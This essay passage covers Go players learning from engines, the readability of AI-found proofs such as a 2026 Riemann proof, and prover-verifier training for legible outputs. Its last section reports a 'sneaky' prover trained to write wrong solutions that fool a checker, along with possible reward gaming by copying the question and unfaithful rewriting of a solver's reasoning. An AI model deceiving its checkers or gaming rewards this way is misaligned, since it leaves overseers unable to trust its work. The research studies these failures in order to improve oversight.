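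The same team got a different ranking when they looked at which openings players adopted. *The dual edges of AI* (2025) tracked the standard corner sequences that professionals had refined over centuries. By 2021, the ten most common sequences made up 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues argue that because an engine doesn't explain why a sequence is good, a player needs great skill to understand it and continue from it correctly. But the top players may also have copied more because they prepare more thoroughly. This finding is compatible with the earlier one, since weaker players had more mistakes to eliminate and could gain more while copying less.

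### Seeing moves and seeing evaluations

Players could study AlphaGo's games before they had engines that showed their evaluations. Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, used this delay to test which of the two had helped. They scored about 1.36 million moves by Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020 and found an average gap of 3.52 percentage points in win probability between the players' moves and the engine's. The gap hardly changed in the 19 months between the end of AlphaGo's match against Lee on 15 March 2016 and the release of Leela Zero on 25 October 2017, when players had AlphaGo's moves to study. It narrowed markedly after Leela Zero came out, though only in each player's first 50 moves.

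South Korean men must serve 18 to 24 months in the military, where they have little access to engines, so players in service provided a comparison group. The gap fell significantly in most months after Leela Zero's release among players outside the military, but in only one month among those in service.

Shin and colleagues conclude that professionals learned from the engines' "reasoning processes" and not from their actions alone. The phrase overstates what the engines show, which is a list of probabilities and expected moves, but a capable player can find a reason in such a list. If an engine recommends a move that seems to have an obvious refutation, the player can enter the refutation, watch it fail, and notice which stone made the difference. Players could not do this with AlphaGo's published games.

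We can't conclude from the dates that the evaluations caused the improvement, because open engines also supplied far more material. AlphaGo left a limited number of games, while Leela Zero could recommend a move for any position, including every position in which a player had just made a mistake. Professionals might have improved from so many relevant examples even if the win probabilities had been hidden. The chess grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's continuations also seemed to learn without any commentary, although researchers had selected the positions for them. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to give one group unlimited engine moves and another group the same moves with evaluations.

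Leela's February update also falls inside the 19 months that are supposed to show the effect of moves alone. If the update helped players, as Choi and colleagues believe, AlphaGo's games may have contributed even less than the small change suggests. But new ideas take time to absorb, so some of the improvement after October 2017 could be a delayed result of studying AlphaGo.

The conscripts are weaker evidence than they seem. They lost most of their practice and their contact with other professionals along with their engines. They could play at most about one tournament match a month, so their monthly averages are noisy and could hide a moderate improvement.

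### Practice, memory and understanding

Even if the engines caused the improvement, they may have done so by giving players unlimited practice games. ABC 17 News reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, spends more than 70% of his training hours with the engine KataGo. Choi and colleagues tested this explanation by looking at professional play after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, an earlier program that also offered unlimited games. They found no improvement and concluded that extra practice was not the cause.

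But Crazy Stone's Elo rating was just under 2000, while the best human players were rated around 3800. Professionals had little reason to practise against it and little to gain if they did, so the test doesn't measure the effect of practice against a strong opponent. It does suggest that an engine has to be strong enough for experts to learn from it. Choi and colleagues cite a similar finding from chess, where the computers of the 1970s to 1990s helped only players weaker than the machines.

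A more serious doubt is whether the measure reflects understanding, since someone who memorises an engine's opening moves will score very well without understanding any of them. Exact matches with the engine's first choice rose after 2017, and corner play became much more uniform. The four most common corner sequences had made up 8–13% of the total for years, then rose to as much as 37%. One sequence that professionals had almost never played reached 18.7%. Players also spent less time thinking during these sequences and more later in the game, as expected if they had prepared the sequences at home.

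Memorisation would help most at the start, before each game becomes unique, and the gains came there. In the Korean data the gap was widest in each player's moves 31 to 60, but it did not shrink from move 51 to move 140. Young players' extra improvement followed the same pattern. Choi and colleagues put it at 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves of a game and 0.050 over the first 180. If both figures are simple averages, the extra gain after move 30 was about 0.02 points per move, about a tenth of the extra gain in the first 30.

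A commenter on the essay *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI* takes this as a sign that players have mostly learned to mimic, arguing that if they understood the moves they copied, they should also play better once the game leaves the memorised lines. Another commenter replied that the opening may be where engines have produced the most ideas that people can use. Middle-game fights depend on exact calculation, and a player who understands a principle can still miscalculate.

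Agreement with an engine also probably reflects skill as well as imitation. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves increasingly matched those of an AlphaGo-like program over 300 years of games. Most of those players lived long before any such program existed, so they must have come to agree with it more by getting better at Go. The steep rise in agreement since 2017 could be partly due to copying and partly due to the same kind of improvement.

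The lack of improvement later in the game may also be misleading. A small mistake lowers the win probability much more when the game is close than when one side is far ahead. If both players now make fewer errors in the opening, more of their middle games should be close, and the same mistakes would then produce a larger gap in win probability. Players could therefore be getting better at the middle game while their scores stay flat.

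Players may also be facing harder positions. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly different parts of the board depend on each other. They used KataGo to estimate who would end up controlling each point, and recorded how the estimates changed when the player to move placed a stone at random. Two areas were linked if their estimates changed together over many such trials. The researchers put these links in a matrix and called its largest eigenvalue tension. Tension is high when a single move can affect many fights at once.

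Tension in professional games rose between 1980 and 2026. It peaked in 2016–2019 and has since stayed above its old level, closer to that of engines. A general increase in skill would not explain this, because tension falls as players progress from beginner to expert. Simple habits, such as how far apart players place successive stones, do not explain it either. Professionals therefore seem to have adopted a way of playing the whole board, not just corner sequences.

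In balanced positions, people's error rates climb steadily through the late middle game, while those of engines seem to stay low. Professionals may now play harder positions about as accurately as they used to play easier ones, which would be progress. Engine-made openings may also lead them into complications they do not fully understand.

The timing also makes it hard to credit superhuman engines with all of this, since the rise in tension began around 2008. Cerioli and colleagues connect the rise with early programs such as Crazy Stone, but those were far weaker than professionals, and Choi and colleagues found no benefit from Crazy Stone even in 2015. Something other than learning from stronger play probably started the trend.

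### The engines improved as well

The studies that measure the gap use a fixed version of an engine to score players, but engines kept getting stronger. In 2017 a version of AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, 3–0. A few months later that version lost 89–11 to its successor, AlphaGo Zero, as *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts. That score corresponds to a difference of about 360 Elo points, and the gain came before most professionals had begun to learn from open engines. AlphaGo Zero's reported rating was 5185, while no human has exceeded 3900, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*.

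These ratings show how large the gap is, but they measure human progress poorly. Professionals mostly play one another, so if they all improve together, their ratings hardly change. AlphaGo Zero's rating comes from games between programs, because people would lose every time.

Handicap games compare people and engines more directly. The weaker player starts with extra stones, and two stones are worth roughly 18 or 19 points of territory. An interviewee in Lantz's *go lives* estimates that the engine FineArt still wins about 90% of its casual games against professionals who get two stones. In 2026 Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo 2–1 in a formal match with the same handicap. It would take a series of such matches going back to 2017, all with the same time limits, to show whether people have been catching up or falling behind.

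It is also unclear whether professionals learn more from today's engines than they did from the first Leela. In remarks quoted by Live in the Future, Shin Jin-seo has said that KataGo became much stronger around 2020, about when he became world number one. But his rivals had the same program. He agrees with the engine's choice on 37.5% of moves, compared with a professional average of 28.5%, so the difference may lie in how he studies. KataGo adds an estimate of who will control each point, but otherwise players still work from much the same display as in 2017: candidate moves, probabilities and expected continuations.

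## Machine proofs, from the Robbins problem to the Riemann hypothesis

A Go engine's win probability is only an estimate, so a player who follows the engine takes some of its advice on trust. In mathematics, a computer can check a finished proof with near certainty even if no person has managed to read it. Mathematics therefore shows very clearly how much an explanation that lets others check an answer can differ from one that teaches them something.

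### Checking a proof and understanding it

A formal proof is written in a language like Lean, which lets a computer check every step. The author states a theorem and derives it from a few axioms, usually using theorems from a shared library called Mathlib. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. As long as the kernel works properly, a proof it accepts is valid even if the author was careless or dishonest.

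A proof can pass this check and still leave a reader in the dark. For example, the first n odd numbers always add up to n², as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. This clearly holds for n = 1. If it holds for some n, then adding the next odd number gives

*n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)²*

so it holds for the next case too. A computer can confirm this at once. But many people feel they understand the fact only after drawing a square of dots and seeing that each odd number forms an L-shaped border, which turns the square into the next larger one. The picture also carries over to new problems. Covering three sides of a growing cube takes 7 blocks, then 19, then 37, so 1 + 7 + 19 + 37 must be a cube as well, and it is 64.

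In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede distinguish a logical notion of proof, which a machine can test, from an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can grasp, pass on and use. The two used to go together, because no mathematician could write a very complicated proof without first grasping some of the ideas behind it. Programs can now produce logical proofs that are not intelligible. They consider the opposite failure, a grand idea without a complete proof, at least as serious, because it can also hold back a field.

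### Three earlier machine proofs

In the 1930s the American mathematician Herbert Robbins asked whether three equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of them state that the order and grouping of terms in a sum make no difference. The third is

*n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x*

where + behaves like "or" and n like "not". The equation plainly holds in ordinary logic, but nobody could show that the three together imply all the other laws. In October 1996 a program called EQP, by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, found a proof after about eight days of searching. The proof was short, but it consisted of long strings of nested brackets, with nothing to suggest why anyone would think of writing them down. In 1998 Bernd Dahn published a revision that people could follow. A person had to supply the readable version,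 but the argument was small enough for one person to rework.

The second case was far too large for that. A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The problem is whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. They split the problem into about a million parts and ran them for two days on 800 processors. The proof took up 200 terabytes.

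That proof is a list of eliminated cases, much like a chess endgame table, and it gives no reason why the limit is 7,825. There may be no such reason. Some true statements may have no proof short enough for a person to understand, so a program that fails to provide one has not necessarily explained badly.

Mohan Ganesalingam and Tim Gowers took the opposite approach in 2013, with a prover that makes only the kinds of moves a person would make, so it can turn its steps directly into ordinary mathematical prose. Gowers put five exercises on his blog, each with one solution by an undergraduate, one by a doctoral student and one by the program. When he asked readers to identify the program's solution, only about half chose correctly, compared with the third expected from guessing. But the program could solve only routine undergraduate exercises, because its designers had given up most of the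 power of machine search to make its proofs readable. Researchers have since studied this tradeoff in language models by training them to write solutions that are easy to check.

### The idea of the Riemann proof

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians have a formula that closely estimates how many there are below any number x. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the true count never differs from this estimate by much more than √x. For the primes below a trillion, this limits the error to roughly a million.

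Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs and encodes the primes. Its zeros are the inputs at which it equals zero, and each of the important ones adds a wave to the distribution of the primes. The further right a zero lies in the complex plane, the faster its wave grows. The hypothesis is that all the important zeros lie on a single vertical line.

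*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, breaks the argument into three steps. The first is to show that a weighted count of primes stays below a bound of about √x throughout certain long stretches of numbers. The second is to show that a zero to the right of the line would produce a wave that exceeds this bound, so no such zero can exist. The third is to use the fact that the zeros come in pairs that mirror each other across the line, so if there are none on the right, there are none on the left.

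Mathematicians understand the last two steps well, so the hard part is establishing the ceiling. That part builds on the simple principle that a whole number divisible by 1,000 but smaller than 1,000 must be zero. The proof applies a much more elaborate version of this to families of highly symmetric functions. Roughly, too many primes would make these functions smaller than any nonzero function of their kind can be. The proof constructs them by chaining together about √x operations called theta lifts, each of which turns functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another.

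### From release to rewriting

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude. On 20 November 2026 he released it as 175,187 Lean files with a four-page note and no paper. The same day, Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that every file compiled and that an independent checking program had accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

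Certification followed on 21 November. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four conditions for it. Lean's statement of the hypothesis had to be correct, the files had to compile, the theorem they proved had to match that statement exactly, and several independent programs had to accept the proof. Two of these programs come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound. A proof can meet all four conditions without anyone knowing how the argument works.

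The first serious attempt at a readable account came almost as quickly. Rubinstein (2026) wrote the guide *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* with the AI systems Claude, Codex and Gemini. The first draft, dated 21 November, had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. The guide deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, in the style of classical number theory. It reduces that inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses but proves none of them outright. Readers can therefore follow the end of the argument but have to take the hardest part on trust, although the Lean proof shows that the theorem is true.

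Experts also struggled with Alpöge's own sketch of the argument. One said in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that it "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean proof gave anyone a reason to take it seriously. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and leading advocate of formal proof, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*).

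On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, posted a much shorter Lean proof of the same theorems, which he produced with colleagues and Claude. The proof has a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable edition of about 300,000. Rubinstein had checked the compact edition by the next day, and all six kernels he ran accepted it.

According to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, volunteers had already tried to shorten the original by deleting code that the final theorems did not use, but they could remove only about 8% of it, and their reduced version never compiled. Sernau described a different method, in which he replaced definitions with their full contents to produce one long, flat proof, looked for steps to simplify, and then packed the result into definitions again. This exposed repetition that the division into files had hidden. Some parts also needed entirely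 new arguments. Claude wrote all the code and documentation, while people gave direction and suggestions.

### What the length of a proof reveals

The drop from 17 million lines to 76,000 is a poor measure of how much easier the proof became to understand. Jay reports that only 6.6% of the original, still more than a million lines, was the final argument. The rest built the tools for it, including a lot of established mathematics that was missing from Lean's library and that a human author would have cited. A specialist could therefore have skipped much of the original.

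Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests that one measure of a proof's comprehensibility might be its size relative to a shared library of known results. Elegance, abstraction and recognising recurring patterns often make a proof shorter. If a proof repeats the same ten-line argument in 500 places, stating it once and referring to it in one line each time reduces 5,000 lines to 510 and shows the reader that the 500 places have something in common.

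Sernau's two editions suggest a limit to this idea. The readable edition has about four times as much code as the compact one, not counting its extra documentation. Past some point, shortening a proof evidently makes it harder to read, because the author removes intermediate steps and reminders that a person would want. Letovsky allows that there may be criteria besides size.

It was also unclear how easy the readable edition was to follow. When it came out, no mathematician had read the new proof from beginning to end, and there was still no accompanying paper. Interest in the proof was high, and Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about it.

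The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems, including this one, treated understanding the proof as work still to be done. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, accepts that Alpöge announced a formally verified proof and calls this a moment of enormous historic significance. But the institute expects reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" to be arduous. Its prize rules were written when formal verification was much less developed, but it maintains that their principles still apply and that these concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding.

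### Other results of 2026

People had got much further in understanding an AI proof from earlier in the year. In May a model from OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recounts how a group of outside mathematicians, including Noga Alon and Tim Gowers, then checked the proof, simplified it and put it in context. The proof was a single surprising construction, and specialists had half a year to absorb it.

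Another Clay problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that a smoothly moving fluid can develop infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. OpenAI released a manuscript in ordinary mathematical language along with the Lean proof, so the lack of a paper can't account for the missing explanation. Four days later, De Toffoli and Duede still thought it unclear whether mathematicians had gained the understanding they expect from a proof.

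On 11 September, in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute said it hoped that analysis of the work would lead to "waves of new human understanding". By December the institute was describing that understanding as already developing, which it did not do for the Riemann proof. This suggests some progress over three months, although the institute gave no details.

Many less famous results had received much less attention. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) describes an online database of problems posed by Paul Erdős, which by August held dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many are probably correct, but for a substantial number, no expert had volunteered to check the proof and vouch for it. Several people who submitted proofs said they were not qualified to do so themselves. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI released hundreds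 of papers at once in October.

The year's proofs differed in size, in how much time people had to study them, and in whether anyone had rewritten them for readers. Comparing them therefore can't show whether AI proofs became less readable as models improved.

### Cohn's claim and Sanderson's proposal

The mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that AI systems are far more skilled at finding solutions than at explaining them. Their solutions may be correct and contain important new ideas, but they are often cryptic and poorly motivated, with needless calculations and complications. Human work often goes through a similar stage, but mathematicians try hard not to leave it there. Leaving a solution in that state creates a kind of debt, because someone else has to clean it up before the result is of much use.

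According to Tao, AI-written proofs often dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the new and interesting ones, or even obscure them. They also tend to leave out how a result relates to earlier work. Tao adds that an explanation can be so polished that every step looks equally easy, which can make it pleasant to read but hard to learn from. Proofs written by people keep traces of the writer's difficulties, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma (a minor result on the way to the main one), and these show the reader where to slow down.

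Both accounts come from very experienced mathematicians, but neither measures how often these faults occur. The First Proof project, which Tao describes, comes closer to doing so. It collects research problems from contributors who know the solutions but have never posted them online. In its second round, experts graded four AI systems' answers to ten problems for both correctness and quality of writing. For seven of the ten, at least one system wrote a solution that needed at most minor revisions. The systems used models publicly available in late May, so later ones may do better.

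This is evidence that models can write up research mathematics acceptably. It does not refute Cohn, because solutions were graded on correctness and exposition together. The systems would be better at solving than at explaining if they also found correct but badly written solutions to the other three problems, but not if they failed to solve them. A referee's approval also doesn't show that a reader would learn anything, as the experiments on rated explanations showed.

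Grant Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, proposed a remedy that concerns people as much as machines. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) asks mathematicians to give novel and compelling "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit that new proofs have received. Such an explanation shows how anyone would think of the idea. A proof can open with a strange definition and use it only later, whereas a motivated explanation introduces a definition only after the reader has met the problem it solves. It may also begin with a simple idea that turns out to be wrong, and then repair it.

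Sanderson chose the word "motivated" because readers can more or less check whether an explanation is motivated, by asking whether it is clear where each new idea came from. This is less definite than a computer check of a proof, and Sanderson expects that there will never be an equivalent of Lean for motivated explanations. But it might be definite enough for deciding who deserves credit.

Current customs show why he thinks this is necessary. Gowers spent roughly half his working time for about five years editing *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, a large collection of explanatory articles. He said he probably would not have been offered the job without a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and that medallists feel freer to do something slightly different. Cohn notes that mathematicians get less credit for polishing a discovery than for making it, even if they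 understand it better than the discoverer did.

### Unable to explain, or not asked to

If models are worse at explaining solutions than at finding them, this could be because they can't explain any better, or because neither they nor their users have had much reason to improve the explanations. The Riemann proof is the most dramatic example of the gap, but much of the evidence from it concerns incentives.

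Alpöge chose to release code without a paper. He first said the written version was more than 250,000 pages long. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called this figure a joke, that the real length was about 60,000 pages, and that he had deliberately made the text longer. Alpöge also suspected that most of the argument was unnecessary. Because he padded the text for fun, it is a poor test of how clearly a model can write.

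But Alpöge's reason was partly about ability. He wrote, "I figured I can't produce anything readable anyway". He also admitted that he had not mastered much of the mathematics involved, so he was badly placed to notice where a model's explanation failed, or to correct it.

The shortening is better evidence that much of the original difficulty was avoidable. Within five days of the release, people at Anthropic asked for a shorter proof and Claude produced one less than a two-hundredth as long, so a good part of the original 17 million lines was there because nobody had yet asked for fewer. An outside developer told Jay's readers that he had rebuilt about 70% of the proof in 35,000 lines, using a single agent and an ordinary subscription to another company's model. If that is accurate, Anthropic's systems were not the only ones able to shorten the proof.

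However, a model that can shorten proofs won't necessarily be able to explain them. It can count the lines of each new version and use Lean to confirm that it still proves the theorem, so it can try one change after another and keep those that work. But it has no comparable test of whether a number theorist would find the new version illuminating.

Few people had seriously tried to get good explanations from the models by early December, and their attempts had mixed results. Rubinstein's guide is the most relevant attempt, because he used three systems to explain the proof itself. The guide left the hardest part unproved, but this is only weak evidence of a real limit, because the guide was a draft from the first two days and grew by 101 pages between its first and second versions.

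A model did better with easier material. On 28 November Claude Fable 5.2 wrote an interactive website at the request of Casey Dunn, a biologist at Yale. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) begins with a sum that a reader could do by hand, then shows why the same number can also be written as a product over the primes. It introduces each idea before the notation that depends on it, much as Sanderson recommends. But six of its eight chapters explain the hypothesis and the mathematics behind it, which people had been explaining to beginners for many years, and only one is about the proof. The site therefore shows that a model can present familiar mathematics clearly when asked, but it gives little evidence of whether a model could do the same for mathematics that no person yet understands. Nobody has tested what readers learn from the site.

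The difficulty of the subject also accounts for some of the gap. The Riemann proof draws on many branches of number theory, and few people know all of them. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as anyone could yet tell. If so, its breadth may be part of the problem for readers, since specialists could each recognise some of the argument without being able to follow all of it. The atlas is only a rough guide, because it classifies the steps automatically and Zador is not a mathematician.

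People struggle to explain mathematics at this level too. Cohn gives the example of Shinichi Mochizuki. Other mathematicians have not been able to fully understand his purported proof of the abc conjecture, a problem about whole numbers. Tao remembers struggling through the analyst Jean Bourgain's papers as a young man, and says he came to understand Bourgain's way of thinking as a result. A proof that baffles experts after two weeks may eventually teach them a great deal.

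This is a frontier comparison, in which each system explains the hardest thing it can do. Earlier models could not prove the Riemann hypothesis, so there is no older explanation of the proof to compare with the new ones. A fixed-task comparison would take a theorem that experts understand well, ask several generations of models to explain it to graduate students, and test what the students could then prove for themselves. None of the cases described here included such a test.

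Some causes involve both ability and incentive. A developer can automatically reward a model for every proof that Lean accepts, but has no equally easy and reliable way to reward a clear explanation. A model trained this way may be worse at explaining because of what its developer could measure. Tao also points out that AI tools reveal little about how they solved a problem, while human authors can help readers by describing their false starts. Records of a model's attempts may contain that information, but companies often keep the workings of their models secret.

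Cohn's claim is probably right about many of the proofs that AI systems had produced by late 2026. The Navier–Stokes manuscript supports it better than the Riemann release does, because OpenAI did try to provide a readable account. It is harder to say how much of the difference would remain if developers rewarded clarity. They would need a substitute for Lean that could test whether a reader had followed the argument, and one candidate is a weaker model that has to check the solution.

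## Training models to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow

Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but most of what language models write is ordinary prose, which no such program can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used a small language model as the checker. They tested whether a large model trained to convince a much weaker one that its solutions were right would also learn to write solutions that people could check. It did, but it solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the answers right.

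### A game between a writer and a checker

The method adapts the prover-verifier game, which Cem Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. The prover writes a solution, and the verifier scores how likely it is to be correct. Both were models from the GPT-4 family, but the prover's initial training used about a thousand times as much computing power. The problems were grade-school word problems with known numerical answers, so a simple program could check the prover's final answer.

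The prover plays either a helpful or a sneaky role, depending on its instructions. In both roles it earns a reward for solutions that the verifier scores highly, but these must be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky one. The verifier's task is to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.

In each round, the researchers first train the verifier on a mixture of right and wrong solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. Then they hold the verifier fixed and train the prover against it in both roles. Both models start the next round from their original state, and only the verifier's training data changes, since it now includes the latest tricks. A trick that worked in one round is therefore likely to fail in the next.

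The reward that worked best compares each solution with others that the prover wrote for the same problem in the same role:

*reward = ± (verifier's score − average score), if the score is above average*

*reward = −1, otherwise*

The sign is positive if the solution suits the role and negative otherwise. In the helpful role, a correct solution that scores 2 points above average earns 2, and an incorrect one with the same score earns −2. Even a correct solution earns −1 if it scores below average.

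Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but it worked less well. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions soon differed so much in style that the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

Over the rounds, the sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to find. One early solution, to a problem about selling lemonade, rambled about the meaning of the word "lemonade". A later one, to a problem about how much two flatmates should each pay for paint, made only one mistake. It correctly added up an area of 1,150 square feet, but when it divided by the 400 square feet that a gallon covers, it got 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore rounded up to 4 gallons instead of 3, and concluded that each flatmate owes $100 instead of $75.

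### What readers could check in 45 seconds

To find out whether people benefited, Kirchner and colleagues asked 75 contractors to judge whether solutions were correct. The contractors had 45 seconds for each solution and no calculator or scratch paper. They saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions and did not learn whether their judgements were correct. The researchers collected 15,983 judgements and left out four people who did no better than guessing.

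The contractors could reliably judge solutions by the original prover, which had some extra training on mathematics written by people. The researchers then trained a copy of it only to get the right answer. The copy solved many more problems, but its solutions grew longer, often solving the same problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people took longer to check these solutions than less optimised ones and made nearly twice as many errors. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where checking is most useful.

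The time limit probably accounts for some of this. A reader who has 45 seconds may not reach the end of a long solution, even if each line is clear. Allowing several minutes might have reduced the difference, though extra time would not help much with text that makes no sense.

The helpful prover's solutions became easier to check with each round of training. By the end, people judged them about as accurately as they had judged the original prover's solutions, although the helpful prover solved far more problems. This result was not guaranteed, because the training used no human judgements. The small model evidently had enough of the same difficulties as people in following a solution to be a useful substitute for them, at least for grade-school arithmetic.

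The evidence on the sneaky prover is weaker. People became worse at judging its solutions over the rounds, which would suggest arguments that fool a small model also tend to fool people. But the result comes from a pilot study of ten contractors who saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected it.

### The price in accuracy

The helpful prover never became as accurate as the model trained only for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts their accuracy on the test problems at 60% and 80% respectively, a legibility tax of 20 percentage points. OpenAI describes the same result as keeping half of the improvement from training only for correct answers, which implies that the prover solved about 40% of the problems before training.

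Clearer solutions may not require a 20-point loss in accuracy. The prover had to solve the problem and explain its solution in the same text, so pressure to write clearly may have interfered with solving the problem. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the trade-off look worse than it is. They suggest letting one model work in whatever way gets the best answers and training another to make its solutions readable.

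### One model to solve and another to explain

Kim and Lee built such a system. They first trained a solver solely to get correct answers, using the language model Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. They then froze the solver and trained a second copy of Llama 2 as a translator, which receives the problem and the solver's working and rewrites the working for a checker model with 1.5 billion parameters.

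The game is mostly the same as before, but the translator no longer has to find the right answer. In its honest role, it has to keep the solver's answer, right or wrong, and present it convincingly when it is right. In its sneaky role, it is given the correct answer and has to argue for a different one.

On 1,024 test problems, the untrained model scored 9.6%, the solver 57.0% and the honest translator 56.9%. Kim and Lee also trained a model in their own version of the original game, with no separate solver, and it scored 22.3%. Writing solutions for the checker to follow therefore lowered accuracy by nearly 35 points when the same model also had to solve the problems, but by only 0.1 points when a separate model solved them.

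However, the translator could hardly have lost much accuracy, because its instructions included the solver's final answer and told it to end with that answer, which it did 99.8% of the time. A program that copied the answer after a page of meaningless text would have scored 57.0%. The important question is whether the translations are easier to check than the solver's own working. Kim and Lee did no study with human readers and offer only their impression that the text became shorter and better organised.

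Their published example shows why one is needed. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. After eight rounds, the honest translator states that yesterday's figure was 42, calculates 3 × 42 = 126 for today, and gives the answer as 168, leaving out the last step, 42 + 126. The sneaky translator writes the same two steps but gives the answer as 126. A reader can tell which is right only by going back to the question and finishing the calculation. The solver's original working was longer, but it included the addition.

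This example shows that shorter, tidier text can be harder to check, though one example can't show that the translations were generally worse. The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and the translator was supposed to keep those wrong answers. Kim and Lee didn't test whether the translations made such mistakes easier to notice or hid them under a neat layout.

The comparison with the original game is also less clear than it looks from the scores, because the solver could write at length before the translator began, while the single model had to produce its finished explanation straight away. Kim and Lee say this could have been another main cause of the tax. If so, letting one model think before explaining might remove much of the tax without a separate translator.

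Kim and Lee also use "faithful" in a much weaker sense than the one defined earlier, which requires an explanation to state what actually produced the answer. They call a translation faithful if it keeps the solver's answer. The translator was told to use the solver's reasoning, but its reward depended only on the answer and the checker's score, so it could have replaced the solver's method with one that was easier to present.

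### Rewarding clear reasoning directly

Later experiments suggest that training for answers doesn't always make reasoning harder to check. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers. Before and after training, they removed the answer from the model's written reasoning and gave the rest to a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, which tried to work out the answer once with the question and once without it. The reasoning counted as sufficient if both answers matched, because the question had added nothing.

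Sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks. It rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 percentage points. On a task that involved rearranging a grid of numbers, for example, the model found the answer more often, but its reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate grids. Yu and colleagues think the model could solve many of these tasks without written reasoning, so training created no pressure to improve it. When they trained the model to answer directly on the tasks with the least informative reasoning, it did about as well as with reasoning.

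The researchers then added the sufficiency score to the reward. The reasoning became more complete, and accuracy stayed about the same as when only answers were rewarded, so there was no measurable legibility tax in this case. A model could raise its score by copying the question into its reasoning, but the improvement remained when the researchers removed restatements of the question before scoring.

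This test was more lenient than the one Kirchner and colleagues used. GPT-4o-mini is stronger than the model it was checking, so it could fill in missing steps that a weaker reader could not, and Yu and colleagues note that reasoning can pass with steps missing. No people took part in the test. The legibility tax may have disappeared partly because the standard of clarity was lower.

Still, these experiments support the first possible cause of a lag described earlier, that training rewards answers and not explanations. Rewarding only answers made solutions harder for people to check in the study by Kirchner and colleagues, and less complete on many of Yu's tasks. Rewarding clarity as well reversed the damage in both studies, with a large drawback in one and almost none in the other. But because these results come from changing what a model was trained for, they can't show whether a larger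 model trained in the same way would explain itself better or worse.

### When writer and checker are further apart

Kirchner and colleagues varied the size of the checker while keeping the writer the same. The game worked about equally well when the checker had used between a thousandth and a sixtieth of the writer's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the writer produced gibberish. With an equal share, the checker did not become harder to fool, and the writer solved problems well but its solutions were hard to read. The researchers suspect that a very small checker can't follow the mathematics at all, while a writer can easily anticipate the mistakes of a checker like itself. They had not tuned the training for each size, so better settings may shift these limits.

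If such a lower limit exists, a fixed checker would eventually become too weak as writers improve. Developers could switch to stronger checkers as this happens, but people do not improve in step with the models, and a solution that is clear to a strong checker may not be clear to a person.

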